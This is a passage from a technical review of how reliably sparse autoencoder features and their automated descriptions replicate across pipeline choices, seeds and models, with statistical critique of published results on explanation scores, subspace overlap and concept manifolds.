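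The baseline matters even more when researchers measure similarity with text embeddings. Van der Ben and colleagues used embeddings to compare descriptions of the same latent written under different conditions. On Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 between a description and its paraphrases, 0.88 when the examples changed, 0.84 when the explainer changed and 0.82 when the corpus changed. They conclude that descriptions stay similar across all conditions.

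One of their own examples makes this doubtful. Latent 4081 was described as responding to titles and headings on one corpus, the ends of phrases on another, passive constructions on a third and comments in assembly code on the fourth. They note that these descriptions have no obvious concept in common, yet the average cosine between them is 0.81. Latent 63699 has a similarly mixed set, from headings to assembly code, and its cosine of 0.84 is slightly above the cross-corpus average of 0.82 for all latents. That average may therefore be roughly what unrelated descriptions get. If 0.81 is typical of unrelated descriptions and 0.95 is the practical ceiling, descriptions from new examples retain about half of the possible agreement above that baseline, and descriptions from a new corpus retain less than a tenth.

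This also suggests that a test across seeds needs a second reference value, which is the agreement between two descriptions of the same latent written from different examples, with nothing else changed. If that agreement is only moderate, we can't expect descriptions of matched latents from two seeds to agree more closely.

### Does the same description get the same score?

Van der Ben and colleagues provide most of the evidence on this. They scored latents from a BatchTopK SAE at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and from another at layer 16 of Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active latents in each experiment. Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring, and it also wrote the descriptions unless the experiment called for another explainer. They varied one thing at a time:

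- the corpus (the Pile, the web text collection C4, Wikipedia, or code from GitHub)
- the draw of examples, with five random sets of ten texts from the 100 that activated the latent most
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description

To measure how well scores hold up, they use the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

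Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance from stable differences between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score across conditions. If $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is 0.03 and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of 0.75 or more good, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and anything lower poor. Their estimates follow, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

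| What varies | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly matters, except in fuzzing. Changing the explainer matters more, and changing the texts matters most.

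The low values for the corpus partly reflect real differences between corpora. A latent that responds to legal language may deserve a good score on one corpus and a bad one on another. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which they treat as two collections of general web text. But the Pile also contains code and scientific papers, so some of the difference in scores could be real there too.

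Scores also vary between draws of examples from the same corpus. Latent 13746 on Pythia got five descriptions that all had to do with formal or technical writing, but its simulation scores were −0.32, 0.40, 0.71, 0.45 and −0.16. Latent 2208 got the same description in three of the five draws, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. A new draw changes both the texts shown to the explainer and those used for scoring. Since the description didn't change here, the difference in simulation scores must come from the scoring.

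Part of the reason may be that each score depends on very few texts. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a comparison over tokens, but in their published prompt they ask the scorer for one number per text. A correlation over ten or twenty numbers has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 when there is no real relationship, so we should expect large swings.

Each draw also apparently shifted the scores of all latents together. The average simulation scores on Pythia in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If every latent had its own random examples, averages over more than 200 latents should differ by only a few hundredths. On Apertus, with a different model and SAE, the averages were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, so the draws ranked in the same order and had nearly the same values. Purity also rose and fell in the same draws on both models. Perhaps the same seed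 picked the same positions from every latent's list of 100 texts.

The ICC for draws counts a shared shift in scores as noise, although a shift that affects every latent equally wouldn't change their order. This explains only a small part of why the values are around zero. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, removing the shift would leave the ICC for simulation and purity between 0.01 and 0.12, which is still poor reliability. However, the shift accounts for much of the largest swings in single latents, including 2208.

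An ICC is also low when the latents' scores hardly differ. Detection scores within a draw had a standard deviation of only about 0.05, the equivalent of one text, so a low ICC for detection doesn't mean that the scores are unstable. With so few texts, the test can barely distinguish one latent from another. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5, and a test can't give stable results when the scorer does little better than guessing. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable, but a version that worked better might also be more reliable.

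More scoring texts would reduce at least the random part of this. Paulo and Belrose computed each latent's detection score from 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so theirs should be about a third of what it would be with 20 texts.

### Do the same features come out on top?

Researchers often pick the ten or twenty best-scoring latents to look at more closely. To see whether the selection would be the same again, van der Ben and colleagues take the top $k$ latents under two conditions, compute the Jaccard overlap of the two sets, and divide it by the overlap expected by chance:

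$$\text{lift}_k = \frac{J_k}{k/(2N-k)}$$

$N$ is the number of latents in the pool. A lift of 1 means the two lists agree no better than random lists would. The highest possible lift depends on $N$ and is about 50 for the top 10 out of 250.

For simulation on Pythia, the lift between draws was 0.82. This is as if, among ten pairs of top-ten lists from different draws, three pairs shared one latent each and the other seven shared none. Chance would give about four shared latents in total. By contrast, when a description was paraphrased, about seven of the top ten latents stayed in the top ten for simulation and nine for detection and purity, but only three for fuzzing.

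Changing the explainer had a larger effect than one would expect from the ICCs. On Pythia, the lifts mean that the two explainers' top tens shared four latents for simulation, six for purity and only one for detection, even though detection had the highest ICC for this change (0.75). The average detection scores were almost the same, at 0.643 for Gemini Flash and 0.637 for GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show that nine of the ten top latents changed. The coarse scores probably contribute to this change, because many latents tie when scores move in steps of 0.05, and the top ten then depends on how ties are broken.

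These counts are small, so the lifts are imprecise. With a new explainer, the 95 per cent interval for the detection lift runs from 0 to 8.6, which corresponds to zero to three shared latents.

### Pipeline choices against architecture

Researchers also use these scores to argue that one kind of SAE is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared three architectures (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU) and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the architecture and how much from each pipeline choice.

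The architecture accounted for between 0 and 3 per cent, except in detection on Apertus, where it reached 15 per cent. The draw of examples accounted for about half of the variation in simulation and over 60 per cent in purity. The corpus was the largest source for detection, at 60 per cent on Pythia and 46 per cent on Apertus. The pipeline choices together outweighed the architecture for all four metrics on both models. (The main text and the full table differ on some shares. For draws in simulation on Pythia, they give 59 and 50 per cent respectively, so these are approximate figures.)

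The comparison probably makes architecture look less important than it is. Latents in one SAE have no counterparts in another, so architecture can only appear as a difference between average scores, whereas a new draw or corpus can change each latent's score separately. Comparing the variance between the three average scores with the variance of single latents' scores across draws roughly reproduces the published architecture shares, which fits this reading. But an average over 250 latents is much steadier than a single score, and someone comparing architectures needs to know how much the pipeline moves the average.

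The set-up of an experiment can change average scores as much as a new architecture does. In the architecture experiment on Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE had an average simulation score of 0.51 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.68. In the explainer experiment, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.67 with the same corpus and explainer. Its detection average also differed between the two experiments, at 0.70 and 0.62, and Matryoshka's was 0.62. The BatchTopK averages may have changed because different latents qualified for each experiment. The conclusion that single-pipeline comparisons of architectures are unreliable therefore seems right, although the percentages aren't the best evidence for it.

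The differences between architectures also depend on the metric. The largest gap on Pythia was on simulation, where standard SAEs scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than Matryoshka SAEs. The two were practically equal on fuzzing.

### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their own pipeline before drawing conclusions from its scores. In their Stability Check, one picks a factor, repeats the evaluation several times while varying only that factor, and computes two numbers. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the top-$k$ lift at least 2. They recommend starting with the draw of examples, which is the cheapest to repeat and often the least stable. If either number is too low, researchers should avoid the metric or use it with caution for comparisons between papers. Passing is only a minimum condition, because a score can be perfectly stable and still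 not measure interpretability. (They also propose a checklist of what papers should report.)

By this standard, all four metrics fail on both models when the draw or the corpus varies, because no ICC reaches 0.5. When the explainer varies, simulation and detection pass on Pythia, but only detection passes on Apertus. When the wording varies, every metric except fuzzing passes.

The threshold for lift is lenient. With a pool of 250 latents, two top-ten lists have a lift of 2 if they share 0.8 latents on average, so a pipeline could pass this part of the check even if nine of its top ten latents changed with every repeat. Anyone planning to study the top ten individually should require much more overlap, perhaps that at least half of them reappear.

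A pipeline that fails on the ICC is often repairable, because one can average the scores from several draws. If the errors in different draws are independent, the average over $m$ draws has a reliability of

$$\text{ICC}_m = \frac{m \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

For detection on Pythia, a single draw had an ICC of 0.18, so five draws would bring the reliability to 0.5 and about 14 would bring it to 0.75. On Apertus, where the ICC was 0.07, reaching 0.5 would take 13 or 14 draws. This is feasible for a few hundred latents but would take a lot of compute for a full dictionary.

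The numbers may not carry over to other pipelines. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer, one layer per model and between 100 and 267 latents per condition, and they make no claim beyond these set-ups. Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases it later scored, which could have made rewording look more harmless than it is. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while those for simulation and detection stayed at about 0.8 or higher.

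### Well-described features that don't come back

We couldn't tell from a feature's score whether the feature would return in the next run, even if the score were perfectly stable. Paulo and Belrose used detection to score the descriptions of latents in two of their SAEs. Latents that appeared in more of their nine runs had higher scores on average, and most of the latents without a good match had low or middling scores. But a significant fraction of the latents found in only one run also had high-scoring descriptions.

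One latent in the first run, for example, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, in the top quarter. It was paired with a latent in the second run that had a similarity of only 0.10 and whose description, about characters embedded in longer words, scored 0.56. Another latent in the first run, for definite articles and similar words in formal and legal language, scored 0.91, and its partner had a similarity of 0.27. Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs to make the contrast as large as possible, so the pairs show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

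It isn't surprising that some latents with high explanation scores don't replicate, because the score depends only on when one latent in one run is active. Both examples concern legal text, which the second SAE must also have reconstructed somehow. It may have divided that text differently among latents that are just as easy to describe. A good description is evidence that a latent has a recognizable pattern of activity, but even latents from networks with random weights can have that. Testing whether the latent replicates takes at least one more training run.

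## Does the geometry replicate when single features do not?

A second run can lose every feature of the first and still cover exactly the same part of activation space. Suppose run 1 finds three perpendicular directions, which we can use as coordinate axes: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Run 2 finds

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

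These also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Since run 1's directions are the axes, the cosine between a run 1 direction and a run 2 direction is one of the coordinates above, so all nine cosines are either 0.67 or −0.33. At the usual cut-off of 0.7, none of the three features has replicated. Yet the two sets span the same three-dimensional space with different axes, which is called basis ambiguity.

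The two dictionaries still aren't interchangeable. Rebuilding run 1's first direction from run 2's takes $\frac{2}{3}b_1 + \frac{2}{3}b_2 - \frac{1}{3}b_3$, and an ordinary SAE can't give a latent a negative value. Its best approximation leaves out $b_3$, which loses a ninth of the squared length and uses two latents where run 1 needed one. If the model's activations lay along run 1's axes, the training loss would favour run 1's dictionary. We should therefore expect the axes to vary most where no set fits the activations clearly better than the others.

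### Measuring whether two subspaces agree

Comparing the spans of two dictionaries is useful only for a subset of latents or for the leading directions of a set, because a whole dictionary of 16,384 decoder vectors in 768 dimensions will almost always span the entire space.

The standard tool is a list of principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two $r$-dimensional subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $A^\top B$. Averaging their squares gives an overlap score:

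$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{r}\|A^\top B\|_F^2$$

This is also the share of variance that one subspace captures from vectors spread evenly over the other. In the example above, every principal angle is zero and the overlap is 1.

The score needs a baseline that depends on $r$. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has an average squared coordinate of $1/d$ along any axis, so a random $r$-dimensional subspace captures $r/d$ of its variance on average. In 768 dimensions, that is 1.3 per cent for a subspace of 10 dimensions but 59 per cent for one of 450. Two subspaces of 450 dimensions must share at least 132 dimensions, because their combined 900 dimensions exceed the available 768 by that amount. A high overlap between large subspaces can therefore be very weak evidence that the geometry replicates.

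### What distinguishes the features that don't come back?

Gerasimov and colleagues provide most of the evidence on subspaces in real SAEs. They trained each of their 96 TopK SAEs on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. The features' reappearance probabilities averaged about 0.75, with peaks near 0 and 1. By the 0.95 and 0.05 limits described earlier, about 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. The other 38 per cent averaged roughly 0.6, so more than a third of the features fit neither category.

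The unstable share varied widely across TopK SAEs on other models and layers. It was 0.5 per cent at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, and 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, with 65,536 latents. But a wider dictionary can also be more stable. At layer 4 of GPT-2, quadrupling the width to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share from 22 to 9 per cent.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the two kinds of feature matter by switching off random samples of each and measuring the damage to the reconstruction. They then put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones), so they switched off four unstable features for every stable one, which removed about 1.6 times as many unstable activations as stable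 ones. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

This suggests a simple reason for the instability. If a latent hardly affects the reconstruction error, then training has little reason to settle on one direction for it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related idea by giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. With $r$ now standing for the error vector and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the activations, they replaced the usual squared error with

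$$r^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

where $\alpha = 0$ gives the usual loss and larger values add more reweighting. Instability fell as $\alpha$ rose, but ordinary reconstruction became substantially worse.

Stable and unstable features also differ in their descriptions. Many unstable features respond to spelling, such as the substring "Tor" at the start of words, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among descriptions with detection scores above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of those for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of those for unstable features and 32 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5, given only the descriptions and some labelled examples, correctly sorted 88 out of 100 as stable or unstable.

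Stable features also got higher detection scores, and perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among them. But about 1,000 unstable features in a single SAE scored above 0.7. That threshold is fairly easy to reach. Gerasimov and colleagues report that each test used 14 passages, of which only two were chosen at random. If the feature was active in the other 12, a scorer that always answered yes would have scored 0.86.

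### Do the unstable features share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues get the effective ranks mentioned earlier by putting a group's decoder vectors into a matrix, computing its singular values $\sigma_k$, and turning these into shares $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$. Then

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $m$. Uneven singular values give a lower number. They compared samples of the same size from each group, and divided by the 768 dimensions of the activations:

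| Reappearance probability | Effective rank / dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| at most 0.01 | 0.59 |
| at most 0.05 | 0.65 |
| at least 0.95 | 0.81 |
| at least 0.99 | 0.80 |

Unstable features therefore occupy fewer dimensions, but still around 450 to 500. Effective rank also depends on the number of vectors, so the figure for stable features doesn't mean they leave a fifth of the space empty. By a rough calculation, 768 random vectors in 768 dimensions would score about 0.80.

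The next step was to test whether a subspace found with one seed also fits the features found with another. Let $X_s$ contain the unstable decoder vectors from seed $s$, and let $P_a(r)$ project onto the $r$ leading directions of the unstable features from seed $a$. The share of variance captured is

$$\text{EV}_{a \to s}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions from another seed captured nearly as much as seed $s$'s own leading directions. The same was true for stable features.

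A seed's own leading directions are by definition the best $r$ directions for its features, so they set the ceiling in this comparison. The GPT-2 results don't include the floor of $r/d$, so a high percentage alone would prove little.

The small gap between the two curves is better evidence. Suppose each seed had about 1,600 unstable features pointing in random directions. The best 384 directions for one seed would capture roughly 77 per cent of its own features' variance, because they are fitted to those features, but only 50 per cent of another seed's. The real curves nearly coincide, so chance overlap between large subspaces doesn't fully explain the agreement.

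This result could still arise without a special region for unstable features. GPT-2's activations vary more in some directions than in others, and all decoder vectors may lean towards those high-variance directions. Testing this requires a missing comparison, which would check whether the leading directions of one seed's stable features, or of the activations themselves, capture another seed's unstable features equally well. If they do, the two runs share only the general shape of the activations.

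A classifier gives some evidence of a more specific pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of features it labels unstable that really are with the share of unstable features it finds, was about 0.7 and nearly the same on a new seed. Labeling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. But logistic regression divides the space with a flat boundary, so it can detect that unstable features tend to lie on one side, not that they lie in a subspace.

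Another control compares trained models with untrained ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* measures how much features interfere with each other when read out linearly, relative to the theoretical minimum. Random dictionaries reach the minimum almost exactly, so being close to it is not evidence of learning. All 40 released decoders were 0.6 to 20 per cent above it because their features are spread unevenly over the available dimensions. SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy of one model were only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent above it, so the uneven spread seems to come from what the model has learned, not from fitting an SAE. Running the subspace transfer test on an untrained GPT-2 would show whether the shared region also comes from what the model has learned.

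### Can low rank explain the instability?

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in generic directions, the other 20 all lie in one plane, and each activation is the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but those in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The subspaces learned for the 20 still agreed across seeds clearly better than random ones, and here they report the random baseline.

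Any three vectors in the plane are linearly dependent. This violates the spark condition described earlier, so different sparse codes can give the same activation.

It's much less clear that GPT-2's unstable features have this problem. At most 64 latents are active at once, so the spark condition only requires every set of 128 decoder vectors to be linearly independent, which is easily possible in the roughly 450 dimensions these features occupy. The explanation would work if the region consisted of many small clusters, each with more features than dimensions, but the effective rank of the whole region can't show whether it does. Gerasimov and colleagues present the synthetic model as a possible mechanism and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature.

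The figure of 0.25 is also odd. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 about a quarter of the time. If each latent were matched to the nearest of 20 latents in the same plane, almost all of them would pass that threshold. So either many of the learned latents were partly outside the plane, or the calculation compared each latent with just one partner. In very small subspaces, nearest-neighbour matching at 0.7 can succeed even when the axes have changed.

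A follow-up test suggests that the true axes weren't entirely lost. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added that latent's direction back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres partially recovered the 20 original features. The method isn't practical because it requires knowing the number of features in advance, but the result shows that an SAE can fail to find individual features even when the data contains evidence of them.

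Their pooled dictionary, described earlier, is a practical way to choose among the alternatives. It needed only about 2 million tokens of tuning. After the same tuning, a dictionary built from the least recurrent features did worse than one that started from random weights. On a standard benchmark, the pooled dictionary had an average description score of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary SAE, and was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single latent. The pooled dictionary was somewhat worse on two tests of removing specific information (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). Testing whether the pooled dictionary itself replicates would require building a second one from entirely new seeds.

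### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts may not have natural axes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models often represent a continuous concept as a manifold, meaning a curved, low-dimensional shape. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, activations form a circle for days of the week, a line for temperatures and a helix for years.

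Several dictionaries can be equally valid when activations lie on a circle. Suppose run 1 covers the plane of the circle with three latents, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point in the plane is a non-negative combination of at most two of them. Run 2 could instead use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The best cosine between the runs is then 0.5, and if the activations are spread evenly around the circle, neither dictionary is better. Unlike in the opening example, requiring non-negative values doesn't make one set of axes better than the other.

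Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent such a shape. In subspace capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the shape and reconstructs every point on it. In tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the shape, such as Wednesday and its neighbours. Tiling becomes dilution when many overlapping latents are active at once and no compact group accounts for the shape. Two runs that tile the same circle can put the boundaries in different places, so their individual latents can differ even if both runs cover the circle completely.

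They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. For each shape, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group could reconstruct. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which is a sign of dilution. On the years helix, most SAEs had some latents that activated every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

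Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs using optimal transport, which matches one set of features to another so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The decoder vectors aligned weakly and activity on random text aligned only slightly better, but activity on a specific shape aligned strongly. They conclude that SAEs preserve the geometric structures that their features encode together, even though the features differ.

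Finding the same geometry in two SAEs is weaker evidence of replication than it sounds. Bhalla and colleagues themselves point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. Two good SAEs on the same model will both preserve the circle of days because the circle is in the activations they reconstruct. It is harder to tell whether each SAE would let a researcher find the circle without knowing where to look.

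Finding a shape means identifying which latents belong together, and their directions are a poor guide. Latents that span a shape may be perpendicular, and latents that tile neighbouring stretches needn't point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with an Ising model, which estimates whether each latent makes each other latent more or less likely to be active, after accounting for the rest. Latents that capture a shape together tend to have positive links, while those that divide it up tend to have negative ones. Both patterns reveal the group, but a group found this way depends on the text as well as on the SAE.

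One response is to use blocks of directions, instead of single latents, as the basic unit. Block-sparse featurizers, which *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies to visual concepts, switch on whole blocks, so rotating the axes inside a block makes no difference. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested them with ten seeds on 128 synthetic features, half line segments and half curved shapes. A single block almost always recovered each segment, sphere, helix and torus, but whether one recovered the other shapes varied from seed to seed. Every shape had its own block in at least one run, so none was impossible to learn. Using blocks removes the ambiguity about axes, but different runs can still find different blocks.

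### Similar arrangements in different models

Even when two base models have different activation spaces, one can compare how the features are arranged within each space. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, pair latents from two models by how strongly their activity correlates on the same text. They then compare the paired decoder vectors with two measures that ignore rotation:

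- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly between the two sets, and averages those correlations.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features in each model, $\|x_i - x_j\|$, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

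Between the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score, a rank correlation, was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the RSA score means that features close together in one model are only somewhat more likely to be close together in the other.

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features related to particular topics. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of layers from each pair of models, with the average for shuffled pairings in brackets.

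| Topic | Pythia-70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

All of these differ significantly from shuffled pairings except countries in the Gemma models (p = 0.07). Shuffled scores are higher for smaller groups, so a raw score from 20 or 30 features isn't comparable with one from 200.

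These results cover only a minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20 per cent of pairs remained, and only 7 per cent in a comparison of two Llama models. It makes sense to compare only features that have a plausible counterpart, but the scores then describe only features already selected for agreement. Shuffling the surviving pairs shows that the pairing matters, but it doesn't measure how similar the full dictionaries are.

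Changing only the seed gave mixed results. Two SAEs on a one-layer model of children's stories scored 0.94 after filtering and 0.73 to 0.80 before. Two on Pythia-70M averaged 0.376 when Lan and colleagues compared matching layers, and only a few per cent of pairs passed the filter. Those Pythia SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, while the ones in the main Pythia comparison were trained on about 8 billion, so the scores don't show that different models agree better than different seeds.

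SVCCA and RSA are also looser tests than necessary for two seeds on the same model, which share an activation space. They would give a perfect score if one dictionary were a rotated copy of the other, even if it pointed in entirely different directions. Principal angles would detect the difference. Lan and colleagues describe their finding as weak universality, meaning that models learn similar relations between features but not necessarily the same features, and that SAEs don't capture them consistently.

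### When does a circle count as replicated?

A claim about a shape is more specific than a claim about a subspace. Two runs can agree on a plane even if the days of the week are scattered over it at random. To replicate the circle, the second run also has to put the days in the right order. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days in a ring, ignoring starting point and direction, so a match in one group chosen in advance would be quite convincing. It would be less convincing if the researcher had searched hundreds of groups for something that looked circular.

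The plane also has to account for most of the differences between the days. If all seven were equally far apart, they would span six dimensions, and any plane through their centre in that space would capture a third of the variance between them. A two-dimensional plot of such data could still look like a rough ring. A paper claiming a circle should therefore report how much more than a third of the variance its plane captures.

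Bhalla and colleagues also ran a causal test, shifting Llama's activations step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. Because the test uses the activations directly, without an SAE, its result can't depend on an SAE's seed, and later runs can be compared against it. A more informative test would compare moving around the circle from Monday to Thursday with moving straight across it. If the model uses the circular shape, only the route around the circle should make its answers pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

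There is no such reference for shapes that nobody has labelled in advance. The Ising method recovered the known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found a new one that seems to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The new shape comes from a single SAE, so replicating it would mean retraining the SAE, repeating the grouping without specifying a target, and checking whether the new group orders unseen sentences the same way, from precise to uncertain. Repeating the grouping on new text would also be important, because the grouping depends on which latents are active together. Evidence from other models would help too. For example, Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

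### What a subspace can't replace

The information lost by replacing a named feature with a subspace depends mostly on the subspace's size. A plane containing the days of the week can still be named, and a position in it still has a meaning. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 0.05 per cent of its squared length in that plane, so finding a vector there is informative. In GPT-2, a random direction has on average 59 per cent of its squared length in a 450-dimensional subspace. We therefore learn almost nothing about a latent from knowing that it lies mostly in the region of the unstable features.

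Large subspaces are also hard to use. Steering requires a direction, and a subspace contains infinitely many. A description specifies when one latent is active, but a subspace has no single activation to describe or score. One could describe the whole subspace, and "spelling fragments" might fairly summarize much of what Gerasimov and colleagues found, but readers couldn't learn from that description which latent responds to "Tor".

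It would also be a mistake to discard every latent that fails to match individually. Gerasimov and colleagues, in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of their paper, recommend cross-seed stability as a "practical faithfulness filter". This is reasonable for claims about individual latents, but a filter that compares only single directions could remove a real two-dimensional concept because each run learned different axes for it. Before discarding a group of unstable latents that are active on related text, it would be worth checking whether the small subspace they span recurs across runs, and comparing the overlap with $r/d$.

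## Can a feature replicate and still be an artefact?

A feature can appear in every run and still be an artefact. An artefact is a feature that the pipeline reports because of how it works or what text it was given, rather than because of anything the network has learned. Agreement between runs shows that the procedure is reliable, but not that its results are valid, meaning true of the network. Song and colleagues warn that consistency can't replace tests of faithfulness, because a highly consistent dictionary can still yield plausible but unfaithful explanations.

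How much a match tells us depends on how often artefacts would match too:

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{real feature})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{artefact})}$$

Suppose real features reappear in 60 per cent of runs. If artefacts reappear in only 2 per cent, a match multiplies the odds that a feature is real by 30. But artefacts caused by something all the runs share might reappear in 90 per cent of them, in which case a match lowers the odds by a third.

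### What two runs can have in common

Starting weights shared through a common seed can distort a comparison, and they may have inflated the matches between layers in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose don't estimate by how much, but a later experiment makes a rough estimate possible.

Features from two SAEs could match only because the SAEs started from the same random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that after 10 per cent of the training steps, the decoder vectors of a JumpReLU SAE still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their random starting directions. The SAE already explained 82 per cent of the variance by then, compared with 86 per cent at the end. If two decoder vectors start from the same direction and each drifts to a cosine of 0.8 with it in unrelated ways, the cosine between them is about 0.8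 × 0.8, or 0.64. If each keeps a cosine of 0.84 instead, the pair passes the usual cut-off of 0.7 without the SAEs having learned anything in common. Gemma Scope's SAEs trained on far more text, so less of their starting directions should remain. One could check by counting how many matched latents have the same index in both SAEs.

Design choices can also produce agreement between runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. When each latent started with identical encoder and decoder vectors, and the decoder vectors had a fixed length, 48 per cent of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run. Without these two choices, only 4 per cent did. Under the strict rule, which also requires the encoders to match, fewer than 2 per cent were shared in either case. The 48 per cent may reflect the design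 choices more than anything in the images.

The same paper cites a method by Martin-Linares and Ling that reduces a dictionary of about 65,000 latents to 197 that persist through repeated retraining. Each cycle starts with the most useful encoder directions from the previous one and keeps them frozen. This partly builds in persistence, so the cycles aren't independent replications.

Runs usually also share their training text. If a licence notice appears thousands of times in a corpus, every run may produce a latent for it. Changing the seed can't show whether such a latent reflects something the network computes or only how common the notice is.

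### Features in networks that have learned nothing

One way to separate the two is to run the pipeline on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens for each of these versions of a model:

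- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout or everywhere except in the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output)
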